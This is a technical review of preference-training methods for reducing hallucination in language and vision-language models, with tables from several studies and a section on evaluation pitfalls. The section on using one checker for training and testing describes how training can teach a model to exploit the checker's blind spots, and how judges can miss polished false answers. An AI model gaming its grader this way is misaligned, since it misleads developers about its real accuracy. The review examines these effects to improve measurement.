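Tian and colleagues sampled ten biographies for each of the 296 people in their training set, which gave up to 45 pairs per person and 13,320 in total. They first trained the model on all the sampled answers with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then ran DPO on the pairs. They tested it on 59 other people and 50 other medical conditions.

The table gives average numbers of claims per answer for Llama-2-7B. ITI and DoLa do not change the model's weights. ITI shifts the activations in a "truthful" direction, and DoLa picks tokens by contrasting the predictions of different layers.

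| Version | Biographies: correct | Biographies: false | Error rate | Medical: correct | Medical: false | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 12.19 | 5.19 | 29.9% | 11.75 | 6.75 | 36.5% |
| SFT with ITI | 18.50 | 5.75 | 24.0% | 10.97 | 4.06 | 27.0% |
| SFT with DoLa | 13.41 | 5.84 | 30.4% | 9.72 | 4.38 | 31.0% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 19.03 | 6.41 | 25.2% | 9.63 | 5.50 | 36.4% |
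| DPO, Wikipedia scores | 17.06 | 2.00 | 10.5% | 12.53 | 3.47 | 21.7% |
| DPO, confidence scores | 11.31 | 2.06 | 15.4% | 11.41 | 4.80 | 29.6% |

With Wikipedia scores, DPO reduced false claims and increased correct ones on both tasks, so the lower error rate didn't come from making fewer claims. With confidence scores, it made false claims rarer but lost some correct ones. On the older Llama-1-7B, the confidence method cut the average number of correct claims per biography from 13.78 to 10.59 and slightly increased false claims in medical answers.

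Tian and colleagues had used FActScore both to rank the training answers and to grade the results, so they also asked people to check some of the answers. For Llama-1-7B, human-rated accuracy rose from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical questions. The medical gain was 18 points by human rating, compared with 27 by FActScore.

The gains were smaller when DPO started from Llama-2-Chat, which had already been through RLHF. False claims fell from 6.41 to 4.06 per biography, but only from 5.50 to 5.25 per medical answer. DPO also changed the style, with GPT-4 judging the Llama-1 model's answers less conversational than before for 31 of 40 questions.

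### Chosen answers the model couldn't have written

Since pairs with a more accurate chosen answer seem preferable, a developer might let the model look up documents when it writes the chosen answers. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, found that this can backfire badly. They tested it on biographies with Llama-2-7B:

| Version | FActScore | Correct claims | False claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
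| Pretrained model | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Pretrained model with documents | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| DPO, model wrote both answers unaided | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, model had documents for chosen answers only | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The document-aided answers were the most accurate, but training the model to prefer them raised its false claims by more than half. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the answers containing facts the model doesn't know, which teaches it to state unfamiliar things. Consistent with this, the model made about 48 claims per biography after this training, up from 36 before, and all of the extra claims were false. It had presumably learnt to write in as much detail as someone with a source, and made the details up when it had none.

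Lin and colleagues then worked on general instruction-following with Llama-2-70B, using the SFT model to judge which of its own answers followed the instruction better. Ordinary DPO on those judgements made biographies 22% longer and raised the number of false claims, as the table shows. The last column gives the share of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions, in which a GPT-4 judge preferred each model to the one trained with ordinary DPO.

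| Version | FActScore, biographies | Correct claims | False claims | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1% |
| SFT, then ordinary DPO | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50% |
| SFT, then DPO on factuality pairs only | 47.1% | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| FLAME | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |

FLAME combines both kinds of pair. It also changes the SFT stage, so the model trains on its own answers to factual instructions and on human answers to the rest. For each factuality pair, it takes the most and least accurate of several sampled answers, and drops the pair if one answer follows the instruction much better than the other.

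FLAME kept the benefit of ordinary DPO on general instructions and avoided most of the false claims that ordinary DPO added. But its biographies still contained more false claims than those of the original SFT model (28.5 against 26.8). Its FActScore was higher because the number of correct claims rose by a larger proportion. A reader could reasonably prefer either model, depending on whether they want fewer false claims or a higher share of correct ones.

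Ordinary DPO also increased false claims on the factual instructions in AlpacaEval, from 29.0 to 34.6 per answer, although the FActScore rose from 38.6% to 41.6%. Preference training can therefore add falsehoods by making answers longer, even if each claim is as reliable as before.

### Learning from sentences instead of whole answers

In the Marie Curie example, DPO pushes the model towards the false claim about London and away from the true claim about polonium, because both belong to whole answers. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, removed this effect by leaving such sentences out of the loss. The reward margin becomes

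$$m_{\text{mask}} = \beta\Big[\sum_{s\,\in\,\text{true}(y_w)} g(s) \;-\; \sum_{s\,\in\,\text{false}(y_l)} g(s)\Big]$$

where g(s) is the gain in log-probability, as before, but for a single sentence s. If each claim in the example were a sentence, training would use the three true sentences in A and the two false ones in B. The sentences left out still affect training a little, because later sentences depend on them as context.

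Gu and colleagues sampled answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 8,046 questions and used a classifier, ANAH-v2, to mark each sentence as accurate or hallucinated. They paired more accurate answers with less accurate ones, then trained the model on these pairs with either ordinary DPO or Mask-DPO, which ignores hallucinated sentences in the preferred answer and accurate sentences in the rejected one. On 177 test questions about other topics, the share of accurate sentences rose from 49.2% to 68.4% with ordinary DPO and to 77.5% with Mask-DPO.

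ANAH-v2 also graded that test. FActScore rose much less on the same answers, from 19.4% to 23.4% and 25.6%, though both measures were higher with the mask.

On biographies, a task outside the training data, FActScore rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. False claims per answer fell from 31.57 to 15.24, but correct claims also fell, from 16.83 to 12.16. When Gu and colleagues applied Tian and colleagues' method to the same base model, the resulting model made more correct claims (15.93) but also more false ones (23.97).

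They also varied the source of the training answers. With answers from a different model, InternLM2-7B, accuracy on the test questions was 59.4% instead of 77.5%. When the model had documents for the chosen answers only, accuracy fell to 39.4%, below the untrained model's 49.2%, and the number of sentences in the answers more than doubled. This repeats Lin and colleagues' result with a newer model and a different loss.

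For a fixed amount of data, covering more topics helped more than asking more questions about each. One question on each of 2,682 topics gave 69.0%, while three questions on each of 894 topics gave 65.0%.

Gu and colleagues think training changed the model's internal knowledge as well as the probabilities of its answers. As evidence, they sampled up to 256 answers to each question and kept the one that ANAH-v2 rated most accurate. They reason that if training had only made good answers more common, the untrained model should catch up with the trained one as the number of samples grows.

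They report that the gap persists, but their figures show it narrowing from 22.9 points with one answer to 13.1 points with 256. A change in probabilities could also leave a gap at 256 samples. If each sample has a one in a thousand chance of being a good answer, 256 samples will include no good answer 77% of the time. The test compares only outputs, so it can't show what happened to the model's knowledge.

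### Correcting the labels

People sometimes prefer a false answer because it is fluent and confident. When comparing answers to a question about the capital of Australia, they may choose a polished sentence about Sydney over the single word "Canberra". In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) proposed F-DPO to deal with this problem.

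One trial started from an existing preference dataset and used GPT-4o-mini to label each answer as factual or hallucinated. It also generated false versions of correct answers, each with two or three subtle errors. If the preferred answer was hallucinated and the other was factual, it swapped the two. Of the final 45,000 pairs, 20,000 had a factual chosen answer and a hallucinated rejected one. In the rest, both answers had the same label.

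F-DPO also changes the loss for a pair to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(m - \beta\lambda\,\Delta h\big)$$

where m is the usual reward margin, λ is a constant, and Δh is 1 if only the chosen answer is factual and 0 otherwise. In the main runs, λ was 100. If β is 0.1, the extra term subtracts 10 from the margin. In ordinary DPO, the gradient's scaling factor falls from 0.5 to 0.12 by the time the margin reaches 2. With the extra term, it starts near 1 and stays above 0.99 until the margin passes 5, so training keeps pushing hard on the factual pairs.

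Chaduvula and colleagues compared F-DPO with ordinary DPO on seven models. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy, and the table shows the percentage of answers scoring below 5. The held-out prompts come from the same data as the training pairs.

| Model | Held-out: before | DPO | F-DPO | AlpacaEval: before | DPO | F-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
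| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 8.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 11.0 | 15.0 | 9.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 4.5 |

Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate of five models on the held-out prompts and of six on AlpacaEval. Llama-3.2-1B had the largest rise on AlpacaEval, from 11.0% to 15.0%, although its rate fell slightly on the held-out prompts.

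The best evidence for Chaduvula and colleagues' explanation comes from running ordinary DPO on the pairs after swapping, which changes only the labels, as in Altaf's control. On all five models they tested, this gave a lower held-out hallucination rate than ordinary DPO on the original pairs. The rate fell from 23.8% to 17.6% for Qwen2-7B and from 29.0% to 26.0% for Llama-3-8B. These lower rates are close to the rates before any training, so on these two models correct labels undid the harm without producing a gain. Most of the improvement on these two models came from the extra term in the loss, though on Gemma-2-9B adding that term to the swap gave no further improvement.

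Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate fell from 42.4% to 8.4%, the largest drop in the table, but better factual accuracy may not be the main cause. Before training, GPT-4o-mini rated 49% of this model's held-out answers inadequate for helpfulness, compared with 4% on AlpacaEval. Many of the held-out answers probably had some other problem, which F-DPO may have fixed. On AlpacaEval, the model's hallucination rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. F-DPO lowered the AlpacaEval rate for four of the seven models and raised it for three, mostly by small amounts.

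Results on TruthfulQA were more encouraging. Qwen2.5-14B answered 58.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly after F-DPO, compared with 50.0% before and 47.2% after ordinary DPO. That test doesn't rely on GPT-4o-mini, which labelled the training data and graded the other results. GPT-4o-mini's grades agreed fairly well with human grades on a sample (a correlation of 0.8). But it gave 9 out of 10 for accuracy to an answer that mostly declined a harmful request, so a model that declined more often could score higher without getting more facts right.

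### Models that describe images

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines an intrinsic hallucination as a conflict with a given source, and an extrinsic one as a factual error from the model's own knowledge. Trials with models that describe images mostly count intrinsic hallucinations, such as a mention of a dog that isn't in the photograph, because the model can check its answer against the image.

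In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) sort earlier methods by where their answers come from. Some methods insert errors into a correct description, so the model learns to avoid mistakes it might never have made. Others have a person or a stronger model correct the model's own description, which gives an accurate chosen answer that the model would rarely write. RLAIF-V samples both answers from the model and has another model pick the better one, but both may contain the same hallucination.

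Yang and colleagues argue that DPO can hardly learn from a chosen answer unless it is on-policy, meaning that the reference model gives it more than a very small probability. Suppose a chosen answer has a log-probability of −150, and a few steps of training raise it to −120 while the rejected answer's stays the same. With β at 0.1, the reward margin is already 3, and the factor that scales the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05. The loss on this pair is nearly zero, but the model will still almost never write the chosen answer.

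They add that the KL divergence from the reference model would be infinite if the trained model gave any probability to an answer whose reference probability is zero. This is true but matters little in practice, because a softmax never gives exactly zero. Raising an answer's probability from 10⁻³⁰ to 0.1 adds about 6.7 nats to the divergence, which is large but finite.

In their experiments, DPO hardly changed the average log-probability per token of 200 descriptions that GPT-4V had heavily corrected. To remedy this, they first run SFT on the corrected and reference descriptions, which makes the corrections on-policy, and then use the resulting model as both the starting point and the reference model for DPO. Tian and colleagues had similarly used all the sampled answers as targets in their SFT stage.

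The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with 4,800 training examples. AMBER has 1,004 images with detailed lists of the objects in them, and Object HalBench has 300 test cases. For both, the table gives the percentage of descriptions that mention something not in the image. For AMBER, it also gives the percentage of listed objects that the descriptions mention.

| Training | AMBER: hallucinated descriptions | AMBER: objects covered | Object HalBench: hallucinated descriptions |
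| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.7 | 51.6 | 55.7 |
| DPO only | 22.6 | 48.0 | 23.0 |
| SFT only | 23.2 | 52.8 | 28.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 11.6 | 47.9 | 13.0 |

Combining the two stages worked far better than using either alone. DPO alone still cut hallucinated descriptions by a third on AMBER and by more than half on Object HalBench, even though it barely raised the probability of the corrected answers. Training against the rejected answers may explain this reduction, since the model had written those answers itself. The effect was weaker in the 13B model, where DPO alone lowered the rate of hallucinated descriptions on AMBER only from 31.8% to 27.5%.

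The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy data. The extra stage gives the model two more passes through accurate descriptions, and that alone helped about as much as DPO. F-DPO's results suggest that on-policy answers aren't strictly necessary, because its pairs came from an existing dataset rather than from the models being trained.

Coverage fell in both runs that included DPO and rose slightly with SFT alone, so part of DPO's gain came from mentioning fewer objects. After SFT and DPO, the 7B model also said "yes" less often on POPE, a set of 3,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. Its "yes" answers were right 95.6% of the time, up from 89.1%, but its overall accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%.

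Yang and colleagues had to add two terms to the DPO loss to keep the model working. One compares a description's probability given the original image with its probability given a copy with 30% of the pixels masked. Without this term, 15.7% of the 7B model's AMBER descriptions got stuck repeating a phrase, compared with 0.6% with the full method. The other term counters likelihood displacement, and dropping it raised the figure to 6.7%. Ren and Sutherland had suggested that squeezing could cause such repetition.

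RLAIF-V, a simpler approach that uses only the model's own descriptions, came close. With 16,000 examples, it lowered the AMBER rate to 16.2% and covered more objects (50.4%). It also hallucinated less often on MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 96 questions about images, in 38% of answers compared with 45%.

In *P2-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) have the model write both answers, and change the image to make them differ. The model writes the chosen answer from the image plus an enlarged crop of the region it was attending to, and the rejected answer from the image with that region partly erased. Another type of pair contrasts a clean image with a noisy one. Its chosen answer comes from amplifying the difference between the logits for the two images, much as Goodfire amplified the difference between two models. Zhang, Li and colleagues report that P2-DPO outperforms strong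 baselines that use human feedback, with a comparable amount of data.

The model writes the chosen answer with a better view of the image and a special prompt, then has to learn it as a reply to the plain image and prompt. The pairs are therefore not quite on-policy, although Zhang and colleagues regard them as on-policy by definition. Lin and colleagues and Gu and colleagues got worse results from training with a similar mismatch. Zhang and colleagues may have avoided this because a crop enlarges something already in the picture, whereas a document adds facts the model doesn't have. They also discard pairs whose log-probabilities under the reference model are too far apart, which should remove the worst cases.

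They also claim that the gradient vanishes for an unlikely chosen answer because its reward goes to infinity as its reference probability goes to zero. But the reward starts at zero for every answer, however unlikely, and the gradient weakens only once the answer has gained probability.

### Online reinforcement learning

Online reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO always train on the model's own new answers. *KARL* (2026) uses GRPO against hallucination. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and the program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, the results are 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely, and uses a KL penalty, as in RLHF.

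A reward for accuracy alone would favour very short answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a reward that adds credit for detail and relevance to prevent this. It also describes a simpler reward that passes or fails each answer after checking it against retrieved documents.

GRPO usually gives the whole answer one score, so it rewards or penalises faithful and hallucinated content together, which is the same problem that Mask-DPO addresses. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) points out that hallucinated content is often a small part of an otherwise faithful answer and argues for rewards that penalise only that part.

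The same reward can also produce DPO pairs. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores several answers to each question and uses the highest-scoring as the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. A comparison of DPO with online training would be fair if both methods used the same reward, prompts and computing time.

Yang and colleagues' comparison is much less controlled. LLaVA-RLHF, a model trained with PPO, hallucinated in 46.6% of AMBER descriptions, compared with 34.7% for the base model and 11.6% for their own method. But LLaVA-RLHF had different training data and a different reward, so the gap is weak evidence about PPO itself.

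### The trials compared

The table sets five of the trials side by side. The last three columns show which other figures accompany the hallucination results.

| Trial | Model | Pairs | Baseline | Metric | Result | Answer length or content | Abstention | General ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tian and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Sampled biographies, ranked against Wikipedia | SFT | False claims, biographies | 29.9% → 10.5% | Claim counts | No | Tone only |
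| Lin and colleagues (FLAME) | Llama-2-70B | Own answers, ranked for accuracy and for following instructions | Ordinary DPO | FActScore, biographies | 42.3% → 47.9% | Claim counts | No | AlpacaEval win rate |
| Gu and colleagues (Mask-DPO) | Llama-3.1-8B | Own answers, labelled by sentence | Untrained model | FActScore, biographies | 30.3% → 39.4% | Claim counts | No | No |
| Chaduvula and colleagues (F-DPO) | Seven models, best case Qwen3-8B | Existing dataset and generated errors | Untrained model | Answers rated below 5 out of 10 | 42.4% → 8.4% | No | No | Helpfulness scores |
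| Yang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Own descriptions and corrected ones | Untrained model | Hallucinated descriptions, AMBER | 34.7% → 11.6% | Objects covered | Fewer "yes" answers on POPE | Answer quality on MMHal-Bench |

None of the five trials analysed the weight update, and three judged the effect of training only from generated text. Chaduvula and colleagues tracked the reward margin. This margin grew with λ, but it can increase even when the preferred response becomes less likely (likelihood displacement). Yang and colleagues gave the most detailed analysis, using token log-probabilities and KL divergences for the 200 corrected descriptions.

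In the 7B model, the SFT stage changed the predicted probabilities by an average divergence of 0.276 per token and cut the share of AMBER descriptions with hallucinations by 11.5 percentage points. The DPO stage after it cut that share by another 11.6 points, with a divergence of only 0.025. This comparison is rough because the divergences were measured on corrected descriptions, and DPO may have changed the model's predictions more on text the model would write itself.

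## How an evaluation can hide or fake a fall in hallucination

An evaluation counts fewer false statements when a model becomes more accurate, but also when the model answers fewer questions, writes less, or makes mistakes that the grader is worse at catching. It can also miss a real improvement, usually because it has too few questions.

### Abstention

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong. After DPO, it gets 40 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on the other 50. Its errors have fallen by three quarters and its accuracy by a third.

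Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses p points, the original model scores 60 − 40p and the tuned model scores 40 − 10p. The tuned model scores higher only if p is more than 2/3.

A single headline figure hides this choice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* that the hallucination rate counts an abstention as a correct answer, while accuracy counts it as a wrong one, and that withholding answers at random also lowers the hallucination rate. Replacing a random half of the original model's answers with "I don't know" would leave about 30 right and 20 wrong answers. This would halve the number of errors without identifying which answers were wrong.

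Most benchmarks report accuracy, so a model can earn points by guessing but never by abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scoring is a major reason why hallucination persists. Only one of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

They propose telling the model the scoring rule in the prompt. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that has a probability q of being right then expects to score

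$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

by answering, which is positive exactly when q is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. In the example, the break-even penalty of 2/3 corresponds to a threshold of 40%.

The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), includes an experiment on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each of four frontier models answered every question twice, checked whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table shows percentages of questions without and with this check, followed by the average score when the prompt stated a penalty of 1 point.

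| Model | Right | Wrong | Score with stated penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors. It lowered every model's accuracy but raised every model's score when there was a stated penalty for wrong answers. The models also abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, which is worse than if they had never answered.

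A model may not follow a stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 checkpoints, taken after the SFT, preference and final training stages of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less.

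A model that answers when it should abstain may be estimating its uncertainty well but failing to act on that estimate. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that as the penalty for errors rose, models' stated confidence remained stable and informative, but they did not abstain accordingly. Training can help. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), a model trained with the confidence target in its prompt abstained more as the target rose, while one trained only for correct answers barely changed how often it abstained.

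Learned abstention can also depend on the wording of the prompt. Moon trained an adapter for OLMo 3 7B to abstain when its estimated chance of being right was below the stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, the adapted model answered 1% of questions, but it answered over 90% when the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words. A developer comparing a model before and after DPO should therefore give both versions the same prompts and try several wordings.

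### Comparing models at equal coverage

A fairer comparison separates how many questions a model answers (its coverage) from how often those answers are wrong (its risk). *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of trading coverage against risk to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to classify.

To draw a risk–coverage curve, a researcher ranks a model's answers by some measure of confidence and records the error rate among the most confident ones at a range of cut-offs. In the example, the tuned model has a coverage of 50% and a risk of 20%. Suppose the original model made 12 errors in its 50 most confident answers. Its risk at the same coverage is then 24%, so the tuned model is only slightly better, even though it made 10 errors in the full test and the original made 40.

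An evaluation's result depends on how it measures confidence. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), Qwen-7B had an error rate of 36.9% at 80% coverage on a science test when its confidence score was average log-likelihood, and 27.1% when the model checked its own answers instead. If an evaluation uses a poor confidence measure for the original model, a model trained to abstain will look better by comparison than it should.

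The totals also don't show how the tuned model improved. It may have given the same answers as before but withheld 30 wrong ones and 20 right ones, which would mean that it is fairly good at recognising its mistakes. Or it may have abstained at random, on 30 questions it used to get right and 20 it used to get wrong, and corrected ten of its other wrong answers. Both lead to 40 right, 10 wrong and 50 abstentions.

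Zhang and colleagues separate these explanations by following each question from before training to after it. They write the risk after training as

$$r = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

where $r_0$ is the original model's error rate with no abstention and c is the coverage. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the number of wrong answers that became right, minus the number of right answers that became wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong. In the example, $r_0/c$ is 0.8. Better recognition of mistakes gives 0.8 − 0 − 0.6 = 0.2, and better answers with random abstention give 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.2.

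They applied this to TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives abstentions zero. Averaged over three models and three sets of questions, the starting model had been wrong on 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined to answer. A filter applied to the starting model did just as well, at 84.6%, when it sampled several answers and measured how much they differed in meaning, but reached only 59.5% when it used a simple log-probability as the confidence score. So TruthRL's remaining advantage over the sampling filter came from answering better, although its purpose was to teach abstention.

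None of these models was trained with DPO, but the same calculation works for any model compared before and after training. It needs only the results for each question, which developers already have.

Dropping refusals from the data causes a related error by making the models that refuse most often on hard questions look better than they are. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests whether models' stated confidence matches their accuracy, instead counts a refusal on a four-option question as a random answer given with 25% confidence.

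### Length

A model can abstain more subtly in a long answer by leaving out individual claims. Suppose an answer with 30 claims, 24 of them supported, becomes one with 12 claims, 11 of them supported. Precision, the share of claims that are supported, rises from 80% to 92%, but the reader gets 11 supported claims instead of 24. If each supported claim earns 1 point and each unsupported one loses p points, the short answer scores higher only when p is more than 2.6.

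FActScore measures precision, so it favours short answers. Its software can reduce the scores of answers with fewer than ten claims, but that wouldn't affect an answer with 12. FActScore also averages only over the prompts the model answered, so refusals don't count against the model unless the researcher also reports the response rate.

Later measures add a form of recall. F1@K sets a target of K correct claims and defines recall as the number of correct claims divided by K, up to a maximum of 1. The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

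$$F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{\text{correct claims}}{K},\,1\right)$$

| | Precision | F1 with K = 10 | F1 with K = 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 of 30 claims supported | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 11 of 12 claims supported | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.52 |

The short answer scores higher when K is 12 or less, and the long one when K is 13 or more. K is a judgement about how much a reader wants to know, so a developer should set it before seeing the results. Reporting the average numbers of correct and false claims instead avoids the need to choose K and lets readers apply their own.

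DPO often makes answers longer, which distorts results in the other direction. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* describes length bias as particularly pronounced in DPO. One source of this bias is the preference pairs. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the chosen answers and a 0.6-billion-parameter version wrote the rejected ones. The chosen answer was longer in 82% of pairs, so a model could satisfy most of the preferences by writing more. In a set of OLMo 2 pairs with little difference in length, formatting such as bold text distinguished the chosen answers instead.

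Judges also favour longer answers. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) examined Tulu 2 models before and after DPO. On AlpacaEval, DPO raised the win rate by 4.7 points for the 7B model and 8.3 points for the 70B model. On a version that controls for length, the gains were 3.2 and 7.0 points. DPO improved the answers, but part of the apparent gain came from their length.

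While moving their DPO research into a full training pipeline, the developers of the open model Olmo 3 found that the model did better on hallucination evaluations but gave "more hallucination vibes". They traced this to length bias (Geng and Lambert, 2026, *Research in the Wild*, talk slides). The slides give no figures and don't name the evaluations, so this is anecdotal evidence from experienced developers.

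The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a length bias in its preference data, where the chosen answers were often longer than the rejected ones before filtering. Controlling for length during DPO made the model's answers much shorter but somewhat lowered its benchmark performance. The team accepted this because the shorter answers were more usable. They also found that reinforcement learning progressed more reliably from the length-controlled model.

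Longer answers could explain why the scores and the impression differed. If answers grow from 10 claims with 2 false ones to 40 claims with 6 false ones, precision rises from 80% to 85%, but a reader sees three times as many false claims. Lin and colleagues found a milder version of this when they tested ordinary DPO on factual instructions.

### One checker for training and testing

Many trials use the same automatic checker to label the preference pairs and to grade the trained model. Every checker makes mistakes, and DPO can teach a model to exploit them, because the checker is more likely to label an answer as chosen when it misses the answer's errors.

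Suppose a model makes 20 claims per answer, 5 of them false, and the checker catches 4 of the 5. After training, 4 of the 20 claims are false, but the checker catches only 1 because the other 3 are of a kind it misses. The measured error rate falls from 20% to 5%, while the true rate falls only from 25% to 20%.

In two of the trials described earlier, the gain was smaller when it wasn't measured with the checker used in training. The medical answers in Tian and colleagues' trial were graded by people, and Gu and colleagues' model was graded with FActScore. The second comparison is less clear because FActScore also defines errors differently.

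A developer can reduce the problem by grading with a different checker, preferably one that works differently. Two language models from the same family, or two checkers that both rely on Wikipedia, may make the same mistakes. People should also grade a random sample of answers from both models without knowing which model wrote each answer.

### Errors in model judges

A judge with steady error rates usually makes an improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose it flags 90% of false answers and 5% of true ones. If the true hallucination rate falls 10 points, from 20% to 10%, the measured rate falls only 8.5 points, from 22% to 13.5%.

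Training can create a false improvement by changing the judge's error rates. If DPO makes false answers more polished, the judge might flag only 70% of them. The measured hallucination rate would then fall from 22% to 18%, even if the true rate stayed at 20%. This is a realistic worry, because *BiasScope* (2026) lists tendencies in model judges to prefer answers that are longer, more complete or more attractively written, whatever their quality.

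A judge's good overall agreement with people doesn't rule this out. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own life, which he could check from memory, and found that frontier models identified known hallucinations with an F1 score of 0.93. If precision and recall were both 0.93, a judge would still miss 7% of the hallucinations. A DPO comparison can be skewed if that share differs before and after training, so a developer should check the judge against human labels for each model separately.

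Simple matching rules also make errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that an answer can fail an exact-match test because the list of accepted answers is incomplete. Moon compared a language model grader with a rule that looked for a listed answer, or for an abstention phrase in the first sentence. On 240 replies, the language model agreed with the final human-checked labels 97% of the time and the rule 84% of the time. Three of the four model families rarely abstained in the first sentence, so the rule found almost none of their abstentions. The choice of grader also changed the outcome of two of Moon's statistical tests.

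### Multiple-choice scores

Some tests, including the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, use the probability the model assigns to each listed option instead of having it write an answer. A question counts as correct if the right option scores highest.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Melbourne" a probability of 90%, "Sydney" 2% and "Canberra" 1%, but the test offers only Sydney and Canberra as answers. If DPO swaps the probabilities of Sydney and Canberra, the model goes from wrong to right on the test but still writes "Melbourne" nine times out of ten. DPO trains on comparisons between pairs of given answers, so it can easily improve a test score in this way.

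Length also affects which option scores highest, because options differ in their number of tokens. An option with two tokens of probability 0.3 has a total log-probability of −2.4, and one with six tokens of probability 0.5 has −4.2. The first has the higher total, but the second has the higher average per token. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Qwen-7B's error rate on TruthfulQA at 80% coverage was 37.5% with summed log-likelihoods and 44.4% with averaged ones. That difference is as large as many of the gains reported in hallucination trials.

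Moon found conflicting results on the two kinds of test. Between the SFT and preference stages, all four model families became more overconfident on multiple-choice questions. The gap between the average probability of the chosen option and accuracy grew by 9.3 points, while accuracy hardly changed. But on free answers with the stated 75% threshold, scores improved in all four families. Someone who looked only at the multiple-choice results would have concluded that preference training had made the models less reliable. These comparisons are between released stages, so the preferences may not be the only cause of the changes.

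Multiple-choice tests do have the advantage of needing no judge, but they don't replace a test of what the model writes.

### Narrow test topics

Several of the main trials tested models on biographies, which are convenient because Wikipedia covers the facts. But a model could learn habits that help only with biographies, such as leaving out birthplaces and dates of death. Monperrus's benchmark is even narrower. It covers only one person's life, but this allows unusually reliable grading.

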